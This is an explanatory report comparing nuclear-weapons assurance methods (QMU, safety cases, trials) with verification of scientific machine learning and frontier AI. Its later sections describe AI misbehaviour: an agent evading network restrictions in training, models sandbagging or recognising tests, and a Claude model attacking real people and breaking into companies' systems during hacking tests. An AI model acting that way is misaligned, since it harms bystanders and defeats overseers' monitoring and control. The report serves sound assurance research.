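Assessing the explanations is essential because explanations of neural networks are usually approximations and can be wrong. Goode and colleagues acknowledged that there were no agreed standards for judging them. A newer poster by Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability*, still presented the levels as a proposal. One version of Sandia's table replaces solution verification with explainability, which is a poor substitute because users may find an explanation convincing without learning anything about the size of the numerical error.

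### A neural network inside an epidemic model

Sandia's main example combines a traditional model with a learned one. Epidemiologists often divide a population of *N* people into those who are susceptible (*S*), infectious (*I*) and recovered (*R*). If β is the rate of infection and γ the rate of recovery, the equations are

d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*/*N*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI*/*N* − γ*I*

d*R*/d*t* = γ*I*

This model leaves out quarantine, which affected the spread of COVID-19. Modelers did not have a formula for how quickly infectious people went into quarantine. Acquesta, Portone and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Model-Form Uncertainty with Bayesian Statistics and Neural Differential Equations*, added a fourth group, *Q*, and used a small neural network to supply the missing rate, *q*. The first equation stays the same and the others become

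d*I*/d*t* = β*SI*/*N* − γ*I* − *q*(*S*, *I*, *R*)*I*

d*Q*/d*t* = *q*(*S*, *I*, *R*)*I* − δ*Q*

d*R*/d*t* = γ*I* + δ*Q*

where δ is the rate at which people in quarantine recover. Everyone who leaves one group enters another, so the total remains *N* whatever the network does. This is domain awareness in practice: a badly trained network can get the quarantine rate wrong, but it cannot create or lose people.

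A drawback of the correction is that its network adds 51 adjustable numbers to the three disease rates. Acquesta and colleagues generated 50 days of noise-free artificial data from a model with quarantine and tried to recover the numbers. Different initial guesses led to different answers that all reproduced the data.

A simplified case shows why this matters. Assume that *q* is constant and that analysts can see only the number of infectious people. Both of these models have an infection rate of 0.5 per day:

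| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate γ, per day | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Quarantine rate *q*, per day | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Early growth with quarantine, per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Early growth without quarantine, per day | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The models predict identical infection curves because people leave the infectious group at a total rate of 0.3 per day in both. But if the government ends quarantine while almost everyone is still susceptible, infections rise about 55-fold in ten days in model A and 20-fold in model B. Counts of recovered and quarantined people would distinguish these two models. Acquesta and colleagues had those counts, but their larger model still had several solutions.

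They also tried to calculate how probable each combination of numbers was. The resulting distribution was complicated and probably had several peaks, so an error bar around one good fit could miss other fits that were just as good. Bays, Portone and colleagues called the approach promising in a later report on the same work, *Model-Form Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Modeling with Differential Equations*, but concluded that calibration needed significant advances before it would be robust.

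In the 2024 presentation, Acquesta listed five sources of uncertainty that an analyst now has to add up: the disease rates, the network's parameters, its size and structure, its numerical accuracy, and whatever the corrected equations still leave out. The network may reduce the last of these, but it introduces the middle three. A better fit therefore does not necessarily mean less uncertainty overall.

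Tests with a known answer can partly substitute for verification. In an undated talk, Acquesta described experiments in which the team chose a network's numbers in advance, generated data from it, and checked whether training could recover them. Training recovered the numbers from some incomplete datasets, but failed when the team supplied only the final number of recovered people, because many different epidemics end at the same number. These tests are useful but easier than modeling a real epidemic, because the fitted model had the same form as the one that produced the data, which isn't guaranteed for a real epidemic.

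Acquesta suggested a more cautious use, as a fast surrogate for models that simulate individual people's behavior. Nguyen, Ritscher and colleagues demonstrated the idea in *Model-form Error Correction using Universal Differential Equations for an Agent-Based Model*. Murgai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026) developed county-level surrogates in *ABM-UDE* because the detailed models are too slow for nightly hospital planning. Developers can measure a surrogate's error directly because they can run the detailed model again whenever they need more data. They still need evidence from real epidemics to show that the detailed model is right.

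### Models of physical quantities, not chatbots

Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), whose scope is similarly narrow, argued that the use of scientific machine learning had outpaced good practice. Their paper on verification and validation makes 16 recommendations and concentrates on models that learn, improve or speed up simulations of physical systems, according to GW Engineering's *New Research Outlines Recommendations for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2026).

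The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which publishes engineering standards, has a machine-learning subcommittee, VVUQ-70. Its chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, outlined a proposed framework in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. Kaizer limited it to models that predict physical values because a framework for every kind of machine learning might be too general to help with any particular model.

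Kaizer also objected that most existing frameworks rely on experience and expert judgment, and so may miss errors nobody has seen before. The proposed framework starts from axioms, statements that must be true of any credible model, and an assessor asks whether each can reasonably be shown to hold. It treats a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which engineers have knowledge beyond the current data. This could make the assessment more systematic, but the assessor still has to judge whether the evidence for each axiom is enough.

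The government's plans for AI already go beyond models of this kind. The 2023 ASC strategy included training foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) on classified data to create a knowledge assistant for weapons designers. In February 2026 the Department of Energy proposed language-model agents that would automate nuclear safety analyses and run large simulation campaigns on their own, according to ANS's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). The proposal calls for "verification and testing harnesses" for the agents' output. Sandia's table is of limited help in designing these harnesses, because a safety analysis is not a single physical quantity that an engineer can compare with a measurement. Goode and colleagues left open whether their levels could apply to machine learning more generally, and what would have to change.

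## The National Academies' proposal, and how far it reaches general-purpose AI

Sandia's table grades the evidence for one learned model at a time, usually a model of a physical quantity. The Department of Energy also wants to use foundation models, which developers adapt to many tasks. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) proposes a procedure for such models to go through before anyone relies on them for work such as running a reactor or a power grid.

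### Criteria first, then three trials

Before any testing, project leaders state how accurate, stable and fast the model must be for one task under specified conditions. If they waited until they had seen the results, they could be tempted to set lower requirements.

A model that is to help control the plasma in a fusion reactor would then go through three trials:

1. In software trials, the model controls a detailed simulation of the reactor.
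2. In hardware trials, it runs on the actual control equipment, so that engineers can check that it responds in time.
3. In shadow mode, it receives live data from the reactor and engineers log its outputs, but nothing acts on them.

The model gets control only if it has met the criteria. It must qualify again after any change to the data, the model, the controller or the operating conditions. A simpler, certified controller takes over if the model responds too late or receives data unlike its training data.

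A model that fails validation under some conditions can still be useful. The National Academies would confine it to conditions where the evidence is sufficient, or return it to an advisory role or shadow mode until it requalifies. The requirements are also stricter for higher-stakes uses. Exploratory science needs reproducible results that respect physical laws. Regulatory work also needs a full record of the data and training, along with tested estimates of uncertainty. Real-time control needs guaranteed response times and a documented way to fail safely.

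### A procedure without its methods

The National Academies concluded that verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) methods like those for traditional simulations "do not exist for, or map directly onto, foundation models". Nothing forces a standard foundation model to obey physical laws. Training starts from random numbers, and hardware and software vary, so the same input can produce different outputs. Classical uncertainty methods assume inputs of one kind, but a foundation model may take in text, sensor readings and simulation results, each with its own kind of error. Commercial developers often withhold a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from the people who need to check the model.

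Fitting past data well is also not enough, because operators need to know what will happen if they intervene. The two epidemic models had this weakness, since they agreed only until the government ended quarantine. The National Academies therefore want tests in which someone changes a setting or a piece of equipment fails.

The National Academies also recommend that the Department of Energy lead the development of new VVUQ methods for foundation models. In the meantime, the department can use these models for exploration, for advice and as fast surrogates for simulations, but not to control or protect equipment or to support licensing. The three trials do not remove the need for new methods, because someone still has to judge whether the simulator and the chosen disturbances are realistic enough for a pass to count as evidence.

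### From one task to any task

The procedure depends on having a specific task. A general-purpose model may write software, answer medical questions and run errands online, so nobody can list all the conditions it will operate under or set criteria for each.

Shadow mode is also less informative for AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps. While a plasma model is in shadow mode, the existing controller keeps the reactor running, and engineers can compare the two at every moment. An agent needs the result of each step before it can choose the next, so if nobody executes its first command, its later choices reveal little about what it would have done.

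No published proposal seems to work out how to apply QMU or stockpile stewardship to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, though QMU might seem easier to extend because it measures only how far a system is from one named failure. The case for extending the weapons laboratories' method to frontier AI therefore rests largely on analogy. Public comparisons with nuclear technology often refer to power plants rather than weapons. For example, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports a former OpenAI safety lead's call for "layers of redundancy" in releasing new models.

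### A hypothetical gate for hacking ability

The analogy can be tested with a hypothetical case. A developer gives its model a set of software flaws to exploit, and experts judge that a model able to exploit 60 percent of them would be too dangerous to release. The threshold *x*th is then 60, and the model's score is *x*₀. A warhead must stay above its threshold but the model must stay below, so JASON's formula for the margin becomes

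*M* = *x*th − *x*₀ − *U*

Suppose the model scores 5 percent and the result could vary by 5 points if the developer repeated the test. The margin is then 50 points and *M*/*U* is 10, which is as good as the weapons laboratories reported for most of the failure modes they had studied.

The score of 5 percent comes from a real test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the flaws of one common type. Other researchers later connected the same model to better supporting software. It then exploited 71 percent of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. If *U* had included this undiscovered ability, the hypothetical developer would have seen that the model was already past the gate:

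| What *U* covers | *U* | *M* | *M*/*U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between repeated tests | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Ability found with better software, one attempt | 66 | −11 | −0.2 |
| Ability found with better software, several attempts | 95 | −40 | −0.4 |

The developer could not have filled in the last two rows at the time. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have found everything the model can do. The threshold is also uncertain, because a set of practice flaws only approximates a real attack.

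One reply is that, for deliberate misuse, *U* only has to cover what attackers could find. Testers can have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version of the model without safety training or the ability to retrain it for the dangerous task. If they can get more out of the model than any plausible attacker, their best score is a usable upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but think current tests fall well short of it. The advantage also disappears if someone steals the weights, so the reply is stronger for amateur attackers than for governments.

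A developer could also record how much the scores of its earlier models rose after outsiders had worked on them. This would resemble JASON's proposal to judge weapons experts by how often tests had surprised them. These records would give *U* some basis in evidence, but only for models that resemble the earlier ones.

### Misaligned behavior and containment

A model may also cause harm on its own by acting against its developers' intentions, a failure known as misalignment. It might use abilities that testers missed, or that it hid by deliberately doing badly on a test. Nobody knows of a measure of misalignment, equivalent to the hacking score, that developers could keep on the safe side of a threshold. Developers can test a model in situations where it appears able to do harm unobserved. A model that tries to do harm in such a test is misaligned, but one that does not may have recognized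 the test, or may behave differently elsewhere.

The most promising reply is to measure the equipment around the model instead. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that traditional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of every critical component, which they consider infeasible for AI. They would rely on the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler "guards" that engineers can understand and test.

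Some properties of guards, such as response time, are easy to measure. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the timings. Monitors detected the behavior within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI's research control system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so most of a delay like this would come from people deciding what to do.

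Analysts could compare the total delay with the time a model would need to do serious harm. That time is the threshold, and nobody knows it. Guards can also be hard to keep simple. Developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.)

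### When the next model is different

The National Research Council wanted any warhead design that had never been exploded to fall between two designs that had. Frontier AI developers usually want each new model to outperform the last, so they have to extrapolate from their evidence about older models.

They try to manage this by watching for precursors, weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The dangerous ability may follow so soon after the precursor that it appears before the next scheduled test, or the two may appear together because the same advance produced both.

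But AI developers, unlike warhead designers, can test the new model itself. They can also test more often during development, so that each version differs only slightly from the last one they tested. A model's closeness to a tested version then matters mainly between tests. Some risk remains during those periods, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or while staff are using it, before the developer finishes testing it for release.

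### Models that suspect a test

Barnett and Thiergart warn that a sophisticated AI model might recognize an evaluation and behave differently in real use, a problem that does not arise with warhead components. If a model's output during a test mentions that it may be in one, its good behavior is less reassuring, though this does not prove that the suspicion improved its behavior.

Clean test results are weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose testers run 1,000 independent scenarios and see no bad behavior. They can then be 95 percent confident that the true rate in such scenarios is below about 0.3 percent. But if the model raised the possibility of a test in 900 of them and the testers count only the other 100, the limit rises to about 3 percent. Even that limit assumes that those 100 are typical and that the model never suspects a test without revealing it.

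Bad behavior in a test is still informative. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model suspects a simulation. This partly addresses the problem, because testers can trust a failure more than a pass.

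### Many runs, few realistic ones

AI developers have one major advantage over the weapons laboratories. They can run the complete model repeatedly at low cost, while the laboratories are not allowed to explode even one warhead.

Running many copies of a model at once could make very demanding tests possible. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of airliners, which must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years for one aircraft system and more than a century for 1,000 of them. A developer that could run a million copies of a model would need only six weeks. But those hours would count as evidence only if the tests resembled the model's actual use.

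Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much an incident rate depends on which runs are counted. Claude models had broken into real companies' systems in four hacking tests, because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, which makes the rate one in 120 million. But a first scan had found possible signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of those transcripts. Anthropic had found three of the four incidents in an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet. That rate is one in 47,000, more than 2,500 times the rate for all 481 million.

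Neither figure is the rate to expect in ordinary use, where models have different tasks and additional safeguards. Developers can run a model many times, but they cannot responsibly test a dangerous one on real targets. They have to use simulations, which may be unrealistic and which the model may recognize as tests.

### Safety cases

Other industries use a broader method, the safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that the method can help show decision makers that frontier AI is safe, although questions about it remain open. A safety case could include QMU's comparison of margin and uncertainty as one piece of evidence.

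On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for using safety cases before it starts or continues the reinforcement learning of a frontier model, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. 卜's article on a Chinese news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that a member of another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument. The training team must answer it, and each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the training run.

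The dissenting report resembles the work of the red teams in the annual warhead assessments, but those teams include experts from other laboratories, whereas the dissenter works for OpenAI. The guidelines do give auditors and an internal oversight committee access to the safety case.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. They say that most safety cases for frontier AI justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that testers found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. A proper safety case would begin with the first design decisions and continue until the system is retired.

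OpenAI has partly met this objection by requiring safety cases during training. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. But Feakins and colleagues also warn against making a separate case for each stage, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. Evidence about the whole process would not solve the problem of hidden abilities. Engineers can explain why a design choice makes an engine safer, but AI developers often cannot say how a change in training will affect a model's behavior.

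### How safe is safe enough

A safety case also needs a target. Engineers normally have to show that a system meets a risk limit set by regulators or standards. On a common industrial scale, a safety function at the strictest level may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a design target far below that.

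Frontier AI has no agreed limit of this kind. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies have filled the gap with weaker standards of their own. For instance, a company may promise that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" but not define the term or give a probability. The paper also objects to general tests of a model's abilities. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no test could certify vehicles in general.

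The companies give no number, so nobody can calculate how much laxer their standards are than Starr's. The criticism still holds, because a vague promise is harder to enforce than a numerical limit. The paper is less convincing when it treats harm from autonomous AI as speculative, since Claude models broke into real companies' systems the following year. It mainly concerns military AI, where a specific use is often easier to define than for a chatbot.

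The weapons laboratories cannot supply the missing limit. They do not calculate the chance that a whole warhead will fail. When JASON accepted a 2 percent rate of surprises, it was mainly judging whether a weapon would work, not how much danger the public should accept. Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic institutions to decide how much risk is acceptable, and technical experts only to estimate the risk.
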